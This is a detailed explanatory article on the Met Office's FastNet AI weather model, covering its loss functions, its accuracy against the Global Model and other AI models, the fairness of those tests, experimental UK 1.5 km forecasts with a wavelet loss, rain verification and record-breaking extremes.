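*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compares a physics-based model with Bris, MET Norway's AI model, which has a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic region. The comparison used the version of Bris trained on squared error and covered Storm Poly, which struck the Netherlands in July 2023. Bris often had the lower RMSE for wind. But where the wind should have been nearly geostrophic, Bris's departures from geostrophic balance were unrealistically large and grew with lead time, while those of the physics-based model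 stayed small and steady.

Fine-scale noise was the main reason the balance in Bris's forecasts differed from that in the physics-based model. When Pasquini and colleagues averaged the fields over squares about 30 km across, the two came much closer. Near the storm's centre, where they used a balance that also allows for the air's curved path, Bris had the opposite problem, staying closer to balance than the physics-based model or the analysis did. The Rice researchers tested this balance in tropical cyclones from Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another AI model, and found notable departures near the centres, even though many of the storms looked convincing.

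These findings support the FastNet team's decision to deal with small-scale noise, since such noise spoiled the balance in Bris despite its good scores. They also reveal a gap in the evidence on v1.1, because Dunstan and colleagues use the geostrophic wind to show the honeycomb but don't measure how far FastNet's own winds depart from the geostrophic wind. They could do so, because FastNet forecasts both wind and geopotential. It also forecasts the temperature and humidity needed to test whether the weight of the air balances the change of pressure with height. Testing whether rising air matches the winds that flow in below it would be harder, because v1 doesn't forecast vertical motion.

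Subich and colleagues regard realistic amplitudes as necessary for a physically plausible forecast, but "not a guarantee of complete physical plausibility".

### Untuned settings and later versions

Dunstan and colleagues present v1.1 as a proof of principle. The new losses have many settings, such as the fivefold weight on wind speed, the weights on the slopes and the rate at which small scales gain importance. The team did not search for the best values, either for each change alone or for the combination. Better settings might reduce some of the drawbacks described above, though the conflict between sharpness and RMSE will remain in a deterministic model.

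The modified loss has another weakness that tuning can't easily fix. Each spherical harmonic covers the whole globe, so the loss measures how well waves match overall but gives the network little guidance about where a particular feature should be. Chappell and colleagues warn that losses of this type can make the spectrum more realistic but the positions of features less accurate, and cite the v1.1 paper when noting that RMSE may get worse. For their UK configuration, they designed a loss based on wavelets, which are short waves confined to a small area.

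Scoring each scale separately also seems to work in ensembles, as the FastNet team expected. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained ensemble models with several scores. The ordinary CRPS did little to control small-scale variation. Scores that took account of scale made the individual forecasts substantially more realistic, but not for every variable at every scale, and the result depended on how the researchers weighted the scales. An ensemble version of FastNet would probably need this kind of tuning, which v1.1 has not yet had.

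## How accurate is FastNet?

On a coarse global grid, FastNet has a lower RMSE than the Met Office's Global Model for most of the variables its developers tested, up to seven days ahead. The main exception is geopotential at 500 hPa, the pattern of highs and lows about 5.5 km up, which the Global Model forecasts better for the first four to six days. FastNet does less well against the best AI models, especially at short lead times. It is probably more accurate than the Global Model for large-scale weather, but the test favoured FastNet, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

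### The 2022 test

Both 2025 papers test FastNet on weather from 2022, which the team kept out of the training data. Daub and colleagues produced v1.0 forecasts for the whole year and scored them with WeatherBench 2, an open-source package that many developers of AI weather models use. The package includes reference data and stored forecasts from well-known models, so teams can compare results without rerunning each other's models.

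The team converted the forecasts from FastNet and the Global Model to a common grid with points 1.5° apart, or about 167 km at the equator. They then compared the two models every 12 hours, up to seven days ahead, on six variables: geopotential at 500 hPa, temperature at 850 hPa and at 2 m, sea-level pressure, and the two parts of the wind at 10 m. They express the difference as a share of the Global Model's error:

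relative gain = (Global Model's RMSE − FastNet's RMSE) / Global Model's RMSE

If the Global Model's RMSE for temperature is 2.0 °C and FastNet's is 1.8 °C, for example, the gain is 10%.

### Anomaly correlation

A low RMSE can simply mean that the weather was easy to forecast. Temperature in the tropics varies little from day to day, so even a poor forecast has a small error there. Researchers therefore also use the anomaly correlation coefficient, or ACC. An anomaly is the difference between a value and the long-term average for that place, date and time of day, and the ACC measures how well the forecast anomalies match the real ones:

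ACC = sum of (forecast anomaly × real anomaly) / √(sum of squared forecast anomalies × sum of squared real anomalies)

Suppose three towns are 4 °C above normal, exactly normal and 2 °C below normal, and the forecast was for 2 °C above, 1 °C above and 3 °C below. Multiplying each town's forecast difference from normal by its actual difference and adding the results gives 8 + 0 + 6 = 14. The squared differences add up to 14 for the forecast and 20 for the actual weather, so the ACC is 14 / √(14 × 20), or about 0.84. On a global grid, the calculation also weights each point by the area it represents.

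A perfect forecast has an ACC of 1, and one whose anomalies are unrelated to the real ones has an ACC of about 0. According to Daub and colleagues, a forecast with an ACC below 0.6 is generally no longer useful for locating large weather systems. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same threshold in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained an AI model on a grid about as coarse as FastNet's, and its ACC for geopotential at 500 hPa stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days.

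### Results against the Global Model

FastNet v1.0 had a lower RMSE than the Global Model for five of the six variables at every lead time in the comparison. For geopotential at 500 hPa, the Global Model was better up to four days ahead. FastNet's relative gains were generally largest at about 48 hours, which Daub and colleagues attribute to training rollouts that ended at about that lead time.

Dunstan and colleagues found similar results for v1.1, which beat the Global Model on most combinations of variable and lead time up to seven days but trailed it on 500 hPa geopotential at shorter lead times. They also tested two models without the full set of loss changes, one trained only on squared error and one fine-tuned with the modified spherical harmonic loss. Neither overtook the Global Model on this variable until day six of the forecast.

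Roughly half the mass of the atmosphere lies above the 500 hPa level. The height of that level is its geopotential divided by the strength of gravity, and it is greater over warm air because warm air takes up more room. A map of these heights shows long waves of ridges and troughs around the globe. The wind at that level blows nearly along the height contours and helps steer the storms below, and a trough approaching from the west often helps a surface low deepen. Forecasters therefore use the map to judge where weather systems will go, and researchers have long used it as a main test of global models.

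FastNet is weak in an important field, geopotential, at lead times when forecasters are preparing warnings. But over the same days it had lower errors in sea-level pressure and 10 m wind, which are closer to the weather people experience. The problem may be fixable if Dunstan and colleagues are right that geopotential has too little weight in the loss.

Daub and colleagues calculated the ACC for temperature at 850 hPa and for sea-level pressure, separately for the tropics and the regions to the north and south. FastNet generally did better than the Global Model, except on sea-level pressure in the southern region. They don't explain this exception. One possible reason is that weather stations are scarce over the Southern Ocean, so the Global Model's analysis there stays closer to the model's own earlier forecast. Scoring the Global Model against that analysis would give it an advantage. However,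 FastNet did better on temperature in the same region, so FastNet may be worse at forecasting pressure there.

### How much of the lead comes from smoothing?

Some of FastNet's lead could come from blurring, which lowers the RMSE by itself. The formula that Subich and colleagues derived for squared error gives an idea of how much this could matter. If two forecasts are equally well correlated with the real weather, and one has the ideal amount of smoothing while the other has realistic variation, the smoothed forecast's RMSE is lower by

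- about 1% when the correlation is 0.95
- about 11% when the correlation is 0.6.

Smoothing therefore helps little in the first days and much more by the end of the week. If it were the main source of FastNet's advantage, that advantage should keep growing with lead time, but it was largest at about 48 hours. The version fine-tuned with the modified spherical harmonic loss also blurs less than the baseline, yet it still beat the Global Model at every lead time on everything except geopotential at 500 hPa. Smoothing probably accounts for some of FastNet's advantage at long lead times, but for little of it in the first two or three days.

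### FastNet among other models

Daub and colleagues also compared v1.0 with GraphCast and with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. FastNet's RMSE was competitive with ECMWF's but higher than GraphCast's, which was the lowest in the comparison. Other AI models of the same generation, such as Pangu-Weather, mostly score between those two.

Beating the Global Model is a milestone for the Met Office, but it doesn't put FastNet among the leading AI models. By August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues treated it as established that AI models outperform the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common scores. GraphCast dates from 2022 and is no longer at the frontier. Google followed it with GenCast, then WeatherNext 2, and most recently *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which adds raw observations to improve resolution and performance. The NVIDIA model of Kossaifi and colleagues has also beaten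 GenCast on most variables.

*Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (Siegert, 2026), a study from outside the FastNet team, provides the most direct comparison with a model released in 2026, Microsoft's Aurora 1.5. Siegert ran FastNet v1.1, Aurora 1.5 and three other AI models from the same 52 starting times, one in each week of 2024. He scored their forecasts against ERA5 on a 0.25° grid, which is much finer than the one in the FastNet papers.

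For one-day forecasts, FastNet was among the least accurate of the five models. It had the highest RMSE for temperature at 2 m, 1.03 °C, while Aurora had the lowest, 0.70 °C. By day ten, FastNet ranked second or third, depending on the variable, ahead of NVIDIA's FourCastNet and SFNO. Aurora and Pangu-Weather were about level at that point.

Siegert thinks resolution is a plausible reason for FastNet's poor accuracy early in the forecast, since converting its 104 km grid to a 28 km one can't restore the missing detail. Near-surface temperature changes sharply along coasts and in hills, so a coarse grid causes errors there from the beginning. By day ten, errors in the position of weather systems are much larger, so the coarse grid matters less.

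The same test suggests that FastNet's early weakness in geopotential is small. At one day, the five models' errors at 500 hPa were equivalent to only 4–7 m of height. The error of FourCastNet, one of the two weakest models at longer lead times, grew to about 92 m by day ten. The Global Model wasn't part of this test, but its early lead over FastNet is probably also only a few metres.

FastNet achieves its scores with a much smaller network than Aurora's, with 62 million adjustable numbers instead of 1.26 billion. Siegert's main aim was to test whether AI models stay accurate when their networks run at half precision, storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32. Half precision changed FastNet's global RMSE by half a percent or less. At that precision, a ten-day forecast on a consumer graphics card took 4 seconds with FastNet and 61 with Aurora.

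| | Daub and colleagues | Dunstan and colleagues | Siegert |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastNet version | v1.0 | v1.1 and intermediate versions | v1.1 |
| Forecasts | All of 2022 | All of 2022 | 52 starting times in 2024 |
| Scoring grid | 1.5° | 1.5° | 0.25° |
| Reference | ERA5 for FastNet, own analysis for the Global Model | ERA5 for all models, according to the captions | ERA5 for all models |
| Main result | Lower RMSE than the Global Model, except for geopotential at 500 hPa up to 4 days | Lower RMSE than the Global Model for most variables and lead times | Among the weakest of five AI models at day 1, second or third at day 10 |

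### Is the comparison with the Global Model fair?

The two FastNet papers use different reference data. Daub and colleagues used ERA5 both to start FastNet and to score it, but used the Met Office's own analysis to start and score the Global Model. This avoids penalising the Global Model for differences between the two analyses, but it gives the models different targets. ERA5 comes from a coarser model than the Met Office's analysis does, so it may be smoother, and therefore easier to match, even on a 1.5° grid.

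According to the captions in Dunstan and colleagues' v1.1 paper, all the models are compared with ERA5. That gives every model the same target, but the Global Model starts from a different analysis, so it has a measured error before its forecast begins. Suppose the two analyses typically differ by 0.5 °C and the Global Model's own error after a day is 1 °C. If that difference and the model's own error are independent, its measured error is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 °C, which is 12% too high. By day seven, when its own error might be 3 °C, the same difference between analyses adds only about 1%.

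In the second paper, FastNet took six days instead of four to overtake the Global Model on geopotential. The change of reference doesn't explain this, because scoring the Global Model against ERA5 should have helped FastNet to overtake it sooner. A more likely cause is that the models in the second paper had longer training rollouts, which can make a forecast less accurate at short lead times.

FastNet also had information that no live forecast could have. ERA5's state for midnight draws on observations made between 21:00 and 09:00, so it can reflect weather up to nine hours after the forecast starts. The same is true of its state for noon, and the Global Model's forecasts in this comparison start at midnight and noon. The Met Office can't wait that long to produce its own analysis. Siegert cites an estimate that the leading weather centres have gained about a day of lead time per decade.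 At that rate, even a six-hour head start would equal two or three years of progress. The actual benefit is probably smaller, because the later observations only refine the starting state.

The 1.5° grid removes most of the Global Model's detail, because the comparison averages about 170 of the model's grid columns into a single value for each box. If the Global Model correctly forecasts a sea breeze or a frosty valley, its score hardly improves. But averaging also removes small features that the model put slightly in the wrong place, which would otherwise incur the double penalty. The test is reasonable for large-scale weather but gives little information about local accuracy, which the Met Office needs to measure by comparing forecasts with weather station observations.

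Finally, both papers cover only one year, 2022. They use the Global Model forecasts that the Met Office made that year, and it has upgraded the model since. Daub and colleagues don't mention a separate year for choosing the length of the training rollouts, so they may have used 2022 for this, which would slightly favour v1.0. This effect is unlikely to be large, because Dunstan and colleagues set 2021 aside to check their models during development and still found a similar pattern of results.

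### Why does the coarser version do as well as the finer one?

The 104 km version of FastNet did best partly because the forecasts were scored on a grid coarser than either version's own. The scores therefore don't reflect the 31 km version's extra detail.

The finer version also had about a third fewer updates in pre-training, and its fine-tuning ended too soon. The standard links between grid and mesh suit it less well, too. With more training and better links, it might have been more accurate than the coarser version even on the 1.5° grid.

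Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer the more surprising explanation that leaving small, fast features out of the training data can improve large-scale forecasts. In the atmosphere, errors in small features grow quickly and spread to larger ones. A network trained on coarse data can learn the usual effect of the small features on the large ones without reproducing this rapid error growth.

They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations that links eight slow variables to 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, had about one-seventh the error of networks trained on all the variables at the shortest step. They also ran Pangu-Weather's networks separately. Forecasts from the network with a 24-hour step stayed skilful for 9.3 days, compared with two days for the network with a one-hour step.

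This is weak evidence about FastNet's grid. The one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour one, so its errors have more chances to build up, whereas both versions of FastNet use six-hour steps. Spatial resolution also seems to have little effect in the paper's results. With a 24-hour step, its 1° model was skilful for 9.1 days and Pangu-Weather, at 0.25°, for 9.3. The scoring grid and the incomplete training seem enough to explain why FastNet's finer version did no better.

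### "Surpasses" or "comparable"?

In September 2025, Daub and colleagues wrote that FastNet "surpasses the skill" of the Global Model. In July 2026, the Met Office described FastNet's accuracy as "comparable" to the Global Model's, and better on some metrics. That announcement was about the v1.1 paper, in which FastNet still has a lower RMSE than the Global Model for most variables and lead times. The change in wording does not reflect a decline in FastNet's accuracy.

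It is accurate to say that FastNet "surpasses" the Global Model on most RMSE scores, but "comparable" is the safer conclusion, because FastNet had a better-informed starting state and did worse on a major variable. Neither word applies to rain, cloud or local detail, which the Global Model forecasts and FastNet v1 doesn't.

In a live comparison, both models start from the same Met Office analysis, so FastNet has no advantage from its starting data. It may even be at a disadvantage, because v1 was trained only on ERA5 and the Met Office's analysis can differ systematically from ERA5. Siegert mentions the opposite problem with Aurora, which may do slightly worse when it starts from ERA5 because Microsoft last trained it on ECMWF's operational analyses. Daub and colleagues say that FastNet needs more testing from operational analyses before forecasters can rely on it.

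In November 2026, the Met Office's project page had maps of the two models' forecasts but no scores from the daily trial. Chappell and colleagues evaluate their newer configuration mainly over the UK. The 2022 test is therefore still the main evidence on how FastNet compares with the Global Model.

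## Can FastNet forecast local weather in the UK?

FastNet v1 can't forecast local weather because its grid is too coarse. An experimental configuration from October 2026 produces UK forecasts on a 1.5 km grid, the same spacing as the UKV's. Chappell and colleagues trained it with three loss functions and got the most realistic wind and rain from a new one based on wavelets. Even that version underestimates the heaviest rain, and the researchers don't compare its scores with the UKV's.

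### What a coarse grid leaves out

Each box in FastNet's 31 km grid covers nearly 1,000 km² and has a single ground height, so a range of hills becomes a gentle rise. ECMWF's *Rationale for high resolution* puts the smallest features a model can represent at four to six times its grid spacing. That is roughly 400–600 km for FastNet's 104 km grid, 120–190 km for its 31 km grid and 6–9 km for a 1.5 km grid. A single shower is often only a few kilometres across, too small for either FastNet grid to represent.

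ECMWF illustrates the effect with a day of heavy rain in Britain in December 2015, which it forecast at grid spacings from 80 km down to 5 km. A strong wind blew from the south-west. In the coarser forecasts, the hills were so smooth that too much moisture passed over them, which made the forecasts too wet in the dry area on the far side. The finer forecasts put heavier rain on particular groups of hills. They also showed a narrow band of rain passing through the gap of Scotland's Central Lowlands and reaching south-west Norway, where there were reports of flooding.

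Showers are even harder to forecast. Small features such as hills and coastlines often trigger them, according to the Met Office's *High resolution model development*. Clark (2015), a meteorologist at the University of Reading, explains that coarse physics-based models use a formula instead of simulating storms. When the air becomes unstable enough for a storm to form, the formula removes the instability and estimates the average effect on the grid box. The model therefore can't show how storms interact and organise themselves.

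On the evening of 13 June 2014, for example, scattered showers over England merged into an intense storm system, which moved south overnight and crossed the south coast at about 5 am. The UKV predicted an organised system nine hours ahead but got its structure wrong. The Global Model, which then had a 25 km grid, predicted showers that died out as the sun's heat faded.

A neural network has no such formula, but ERA5 comes from a physics-based model that has one. ERA5 doesn't show individual thunderstorms, so a network trained only on it needs finer data to learn what one looks like. The UKV's analyses can provide that data. In *Convection-permitting models*, Clark, Roberts and colleagues (2016) call models like the UKV a step change in rainfall forecasting. But in *Very High Resolution NWP Research at the Met Office*, Lean, Hanley and Halliwell point out that even a 1.5 km grid is too coarse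 for many of the UK's convective clouds.

### Two forecasts in one pass

The UKV takes the weather at its edges from the Global Model. The new FastNet configuration instead calculates the global and UK forecasts together, using a separate encoder and decoder for each and a shared mesh. A depression over the Atlantic can therefore affect the UK forecast within a single six-hour step.

The mesh points are about 110 km apart over most of the world and 4 km apart over the UK. The finer spacing takes five more rounds of subdivision, which would require 42 million points if applied to the whole globe. If the fine region matches the UKV's inner grid of 622 × 810 points, it covers 0.2% of the Earth's surface and needs about 90,000 mesh points, more than twice the 41,000 in the standard global mesh.

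Both forecasts run to ten days in six-hour steps. The UKV's longest forecasts stop at five days.

### Training on a long record and a short one

Chappell and colleagues had 43 years of ERA5 data but used only three years of UKV analyses. At four states a day, that is about 63,000 examples of global weather and 4,400 of UK weather. They therefore trained the network on large-scale weather first and added UK weather afterwards.

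| Stage | Training data | Forecast steps per example | Updates | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA5 at 104 km, 1980–2022 | 1 | 100,000 | 540 |
| 2 | ERA5 at 31 km, 1980–2022 | 1 | 50,000 | 720 |
| 3a | ERA5 at 31 km and UKV analyses at 1.5 km, 2020–2022 | 1 | 25,000 | 800 |
| 3b | As in 3a | 2 to 12 | 3,200 | 400 |

The two UK stages account for about half of the 2,460 processor-hours. In these stages, the global forecast makes up 67% of the loss by weight and the UK forecast 33%. Without these weights, the UK would have made up less than 1% of the loss because it covers so little of the globe, and the network could have reached almost the same loss without learning to forecast UK weather well.

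Unlike ERA5, the short UK record doesn't all come from one version of the model, because the Met Office upgraded its forecasting suite in May 2022, partway through the period. By January 2026 the UKV also had a newer scientific configuration, so FastNet was trained on output from an older version of the model it might one day run alongside.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the fine-scale noise in Bris, a Norwegian model, may come partly from the imbalance in its training, which used 43 years of coarse data and 3.3 years of fine data. FastNet's training has almost the same imbalance, so it may have the same problem. But they also suspect Bris's mesh, and haven't established which of the two is responsible.

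### How the wavelet loss works

A wavelet covers only a small area, unlike the global waves in v1.1's spherical harmonic loss, so it can describe a feature's position as well as its size.

The calculation first splits each map into a smoother version and the fine detail that the smoothing removed. The program sorts this detail by direction into six groups, then splits the smoother map again, at twice the scale. On the UK grid it does this six times. The first level picks out ripples roughly 3–6 km long, the second 6–12 km and the third 12–24 km, up to about 100–200 km at the sixth. A smooth map of the largest features remains.

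A band is one combination of level and direction. For each band, the program has a map of how strongly the field ripples at each place. A cold front would give strong values along a line, in the bands that match its direction, and weak values elsewhere.

The program does this for both the forecast and the analysis, then compares them band by band. The loss for each band has the same form as in the spherical harmonic version, with a and b now the band's overall strength in the forecast and the analysis, and C the coherence between their values at the same places:

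(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − C)

The program adds up all 36 bands, with equal weights, and includes the ordinary squared error of the smooth map that was left over.

For comparison, Chappell and colleagues trained another version with a loss based on Fourier waves, which run from one side of the UK region to the other. If a forecast has too little detail over the Scottish Highlands, strengthening one of these waves adds ripples there, but also over the North Sea, where they may not belong. Strengthening a wavelet instead changes only the area around it.

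#### Testing the loss on a blurred map

Chappell and colleagues tested this on a map of temperature at 2 m that they had blurred. They averaged each point with its neighbours, using a bell-shaped weighting with a standard deviation of three grid cells, or 4.5 km. By the standard formula for such a filter, this weakens ripples 12 km long by 94%, those 24 km long by half, and those 100 km long by only 4%.

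The second and third wavelet levels, which cover variations at scales of about 6–24 km, accounted for about 81% of the loss. The finest level had lost an even larger share of its detail, but temperature varies little at that scale. The leftover smooth map contributed almost nothing, as it should, because the blurring had hardly changed it.

They also mapped the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the forecast at each point would change the loss. Training uses gradients to adjust the network. The gradient of the Fourier loss was spread over much of the region, while that of the wavelet loss was concentrated over land, especially in mountainous areas such as the Highlands, where blurring had removed real variation. Squared error also produced a local gradient but didn't distinguish between errors at different scales.

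A second test used a forecast with errors at every scale, made by adding random noise to the weather from six hours earlier. The leftover smooth map now made up 80% of the loss but only 46% of the combined size of the gradients. Fine detail can therefore influence training even when large-scale errors make up most of the loss.

This also seems to happen in real training. For rainfall, the point-by-point squared error stopped improving fairly early in stage 3a, but the wavelet loss kept falling, so the network was still getting better at predicting the structure of the rain.

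#### What the loss can't remove

The wavelet loss reduces the incentive to blur, but some of it remains because the program adds up the power over the whole region. Take the earlier example of a gust of strength 10 that will hit either A or B with equal probability, and treat the strength at each place as the value in one wavelet band. The expected losses are

- 100 for a forecast of 10 at one place and 0 at the other
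- about 67 for a forecast of 5 at both places
- about 59 for a forecast of 7 at both places.

Squared error is lowest for a forecast of 5 at both places, and the wavelet loss is lowest for a forecast of 7 at both. The forecast of 7 has the right total power but spreads it over two places, so it doesn't reach the true peak. It would also fall short of 8, the strength at which damage began in that example. The new loss should therefore produce stronger winds and rain without fully restoring the extremes.

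The extra calculation slowed training by about 20% in the first two stages. It did not slow the UK stages, where loading the data took longer than calculating the loss.

### Scores at weather stations

The test covered 2023, which was not in the training data. The versions trained on squared error, the Fourier loss and the wavelet loss each made a new forecast every six hours. Chappell and colleagues compared these forecasts with observations from 114 UK weather stations.

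The researchers calculated the RMSE at each station and also used neighbourhood scoring. This treats the forecast values at the grid points around a station as an ensemble, so a forecast that puts a shower slightly in the wrong place still gets some credit. The neighbourhoods were squares of 3, 7 and 11 grid points a side, or about 4.5, 10.5 and 16.5 km across.

Suppose a station records 6 mm of rain. One forecast has 6 mm at three of the nine points at and around the station and nothing at the other six, including the point at the station. A blurred forecast has 2 mm at all nine points. Both forecasts have the same total rain.

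| | Squared error at the station | Neighbourhood score (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp shower, slightly misplaced | 36 | 2.5 |
| Blurred rain | 16 | 4 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the blurred forecast does better on RMSE and the sharp one does better on the neighbourhood score. The neighbourhood score is closer to how forecasters work. ECMWF notes that people who issue warnings typically look at the area around a point and don't take the value at each grid point literally.

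In the 2023 results, the wavelet version also generally had better neighbourhood scores than the squared-error version, but usually a slightly higher RMSE, particularly for rain. The neighbourhood scores improved most clearly for wind at 10 m, at all three neighbourhood sizes. The improvements for temperature and rain were smaller and less consistent at longer lead times.

Chappell and colleagues warn that a better neighbourhood score doesn't prove that the forecast contains the right features a few kilometres out of place, because the score can also improve when the average value or the amount of local variation is more realistic.

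The wavelet version generally beat the Fourier version on both kinds of score, although the comparison isn't quite even. The Fourier version used its special loss only for the UK and squared error for the rest of the world, while the wavelet version used wavelets everywhere, at every stage of training. Some of the wavelet version's advantage may therefore come from better global forecasts rather than from how it handles local detail.

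Stations also sample very little of a 1.5 km forecast. Mittermaier (2015) noted in *Exploring the impact of neighbourhood size and height stratification in neighbourhood-based methods* that, for the UKV, about 130 grid points near stations had to represent a grid of more than 500,000. Neighbourhood methods use more of the forecast without adding observations.

The versions differed much more in their power spectra, which cover the whole map. At 24 hours, the wavelet version had the amount of fine detail closest to that in the UKV analyses, most clearly for wind and rain. The Fourier version recovered only part of the detail lost by training with squared error. The wavelet loss also removed most of the false mesh-related ripples. A loss that simply rewarded more detail could have made them stronger.

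### Is the rain realistic?

Rain is the hardest test because it is often heavy in one place and absent a few kilometres away. Chappell and colleagues compare forecasts made 24 hours ahead for midnight on 14 October 2023 with a radar map. The wavelet version predicted concentrated areas of rain, which looked much more like the radar map than the squared-error version's widespread drizzle.

To see whether this held over the year, they compared the heaviest rain in the forecasts with the heaviest rain in the reference data, regardless of where or when it fell. The wavelet version came closest at lead times of one, three and five days. Even at short lead times, all three versions still underestimated the heaviest rain, especially its rate at a single moment. The gust example suggests this is partly because the loss is still lower when a forecast spreads uncertain rain over several places.

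Another measure, the Fractions Skill Score, tests location as well. It compares the share of points in a neighbourhood where forecast rain exceeds a threshold with the share where observed rain does. A perfect forecast scores 1. At 24 hours, the wavelet version scored higher than the squared-error version for almost every threshold and neighbourhood size, with the largest gains for heavy rain and wide neighbourhoods. Its gains over the Fourier version were smaller but followed the same pattern, and Chappell and colleagues attribute them to the wavelets' ability to localise features.

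This conclusion may be too strong. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) shows that the score also depends on how often a model forecasts rain, and that a model can score higher by forecasting rain too often. If the forecast and observed shares have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a standard deviation equal to the observed average, Antonio's formula gives 0.75 for a forecast with the right amount of rain coverage, 0.77 for one with 30% too much, and 0.69 for one with 30% too little.

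The squared-error and Fourier versions underestimate heavy rain more than the wavelet version does, so they would probably score worse even if all three located the rain equally well. Reducing this underestimate is an improvement, but a different one from putting the rain in the right place. Antonio recommends using percentiles as thresholds, for example by comparing the wettest 5% of points in the forecast with the wettest 5% in the observations. Chappell and colleagues seem to have used fixed amounts of rain instead. Repeating the test with percentiles would show how much of the wavelet version's gain comes from locating the rain better.

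### Six hours is a long time for a thunderstorm

FastNet's UK grid is as fine as the UKV's, but its time step is still six hours. According to Clark, a thunderstorm lasts a couple of hours, compared with a couple of days for a depression. A storm can therefore form and disappear between two consecutive FastNet outputs. The six-hour total would still include its rain, but 20 mm could mean steady rain all afternoon or a half-hour downpour that floods a street.

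FastNet's long time step may also explain a fault in its rainfall maps. Showers that move with the wind leave long streaks of rain over six hours. The UKV forecast for 14 October shows these streaks, but neither the wavelet version nor the squared-error version of FastNet fully reproduces them. The UKV moves each shower forward a minute at a time, whereas FastNet predicts the whole streak in one step.

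A shorter time step would make the output more useful for warnings, though errors could build up over the extra steps. Chappell and colleagues didn't test this.

### How would it compare with the UKV?

The published scores compare the three FastNet versions with one another, so they can't show whether any of them is more accurate than UKV forecasts. The spectra can't show this either, because they compare FastNet with the UKV analyses it was trained to predict, and a forecast can have the same amount of detail as the analyses but put it in the wrong place.

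Results from other models, such as Bris, give some idea of what to expect from FastNet. Pasquini and colleagues found that Bris's six-hour forecast of Storm Poly placed the storm's centre about 17 km from its position in the analysis, almost as close as the physics-based model's 14 km. But its strongest wind at 10 m was 23.5 m/s, compared with 26.1 m/s in the physics-based forecast and 26.4 m/s in the analysis. In Bris's 30-hour forecast, the strong winds about 1.5 km up on the storm's southern side were at least 10 m/s too weak.

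Bris also missed most of the small updraughts and downdraughts in the storm. Where winds spread apart or come together, air has to rise or sink to compensate, but at small scales Bris's vertical winds did not match its horizontal winds. That version of Bris used squared error, so FastNet's wavelet version might do better, but Chappell and colleagues haven't tested whether its winds are physically consistent.

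*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) reports more encouraging results for AI on heavy rain in the United States. It compared GraphCast, which has a 28 km grid, with HRRR, a physics-based model with a 3 km grid. It scored 973 forecasts from each model, made from 2022 to 2024, against weather station observations over neighbourhoods of equal size. HRRR was better at forecasting extreme rain only at short lead times. From 24 hours onwards, GraphCast was slightly better at distinguishing occasions with heavy rain from those without.

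The size of the neighbourhood affected how the models ranked, and larger neighbourhoods helped HRRR more than GraphCast on extreme rain. A comparison between FastNet and the UKV should therefore report results for several sizes. It should also start both models from analyses that were available at the time.

The UKV would probably have its largest advantage in the first few hours. The Met Office restarts it every hour with the latest observations, and a model has some chance of following an individual storm over such a short period. FastNet might catch up after a day or so, when the positions of individual showers are no longer predictable and accuracy depends more on the large-scale weather.

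At those lead times, though, a sharp map from either model can be misleading. A forecast three days ahead may show a downpour over Leeds when one is equally likely over Sheffield. Clark and colleagues conclude that forecasting local rain therefore requires ensembles, but the new FastNet configuration still gives a single forecast. Chappell and colleagues suggest that the wavelet method could also help to train a model that forecasts probabilities, but they have not yet tried this.

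## Can FastNet forecast extremes it has never seen, and can it do without physics-based models?

The FastNet papers don't test the model on weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Similar AI models have tended to underestimate the severity of record heat, cold and wind, although newer AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat. FastNet needs physics-based models for its training data and for the starting state of every forecast. Experimental systems can now start forecasts directly from observations, so FastNet may not always need physics-based models for the starting state.

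### Weather outside the record

FastNet v1.1 was trained on the weather of 1980 to 2020. Later years can bring weather that this record doesn't contain, and a warming climate makes that more likely, especially for heat. Researchers call an event a "grey swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data has no example of it. The equations in a physics-based model apply to a 41 °C day just as they do to a 31 °C day, but a neural network is fitted only to the days in its training data, and its behaviour beyond them is hard to predict.

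In her interview with AI Magazine, Kirstine Dale gave major heatwaves and extreme flooding as examples of grey swans and concluded, "That's why physics still matters." The magazine adds that physics-based models also matter because they help forecasters understand why the atmosphere behaves as it does and can generate artificial training data as the climate moves away from past observations.

### Record heat, cold and wind

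Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this worry in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest values in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any 2020 value beyond these limits as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They counted each grid point and time separately, so one heatwave can produce thousands of records.

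One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better than all three AI models at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. Results for 2018 were similar.

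The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues infer that the forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

### A cap, or just smoothing?

Smoothing alone could produce much of this pattern, because training on squared error pulls forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. On days that turned out exceptionally hot, that average will usually have been too low, even for a perfectly trained network that had no trouble forecasting temperatures beyond those in its training data.

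Suppose temperatures and forecasts both follow bell curves, and their correlation is 0.95. By the smoothing formula that Subich and colleagues derived, the ideal forecast has 95% of the real variation. On days 12 °C above normal, it is about 1.2 °C too low on average, while a forecast with the same correlation and fully realistic variation is 0.6 °C too low. On days 14 °C above normal, these shortfalls grow to 1.4 and 0.7 °C. If forecasts have no cap, both shortfalls grow in proportion to the departure from normal. A strict cap at 12 °C above normal would make the shortfall grow much faster beyond that point, because every forecast for a day 14 °C above normal would be at least 2 °C too low.

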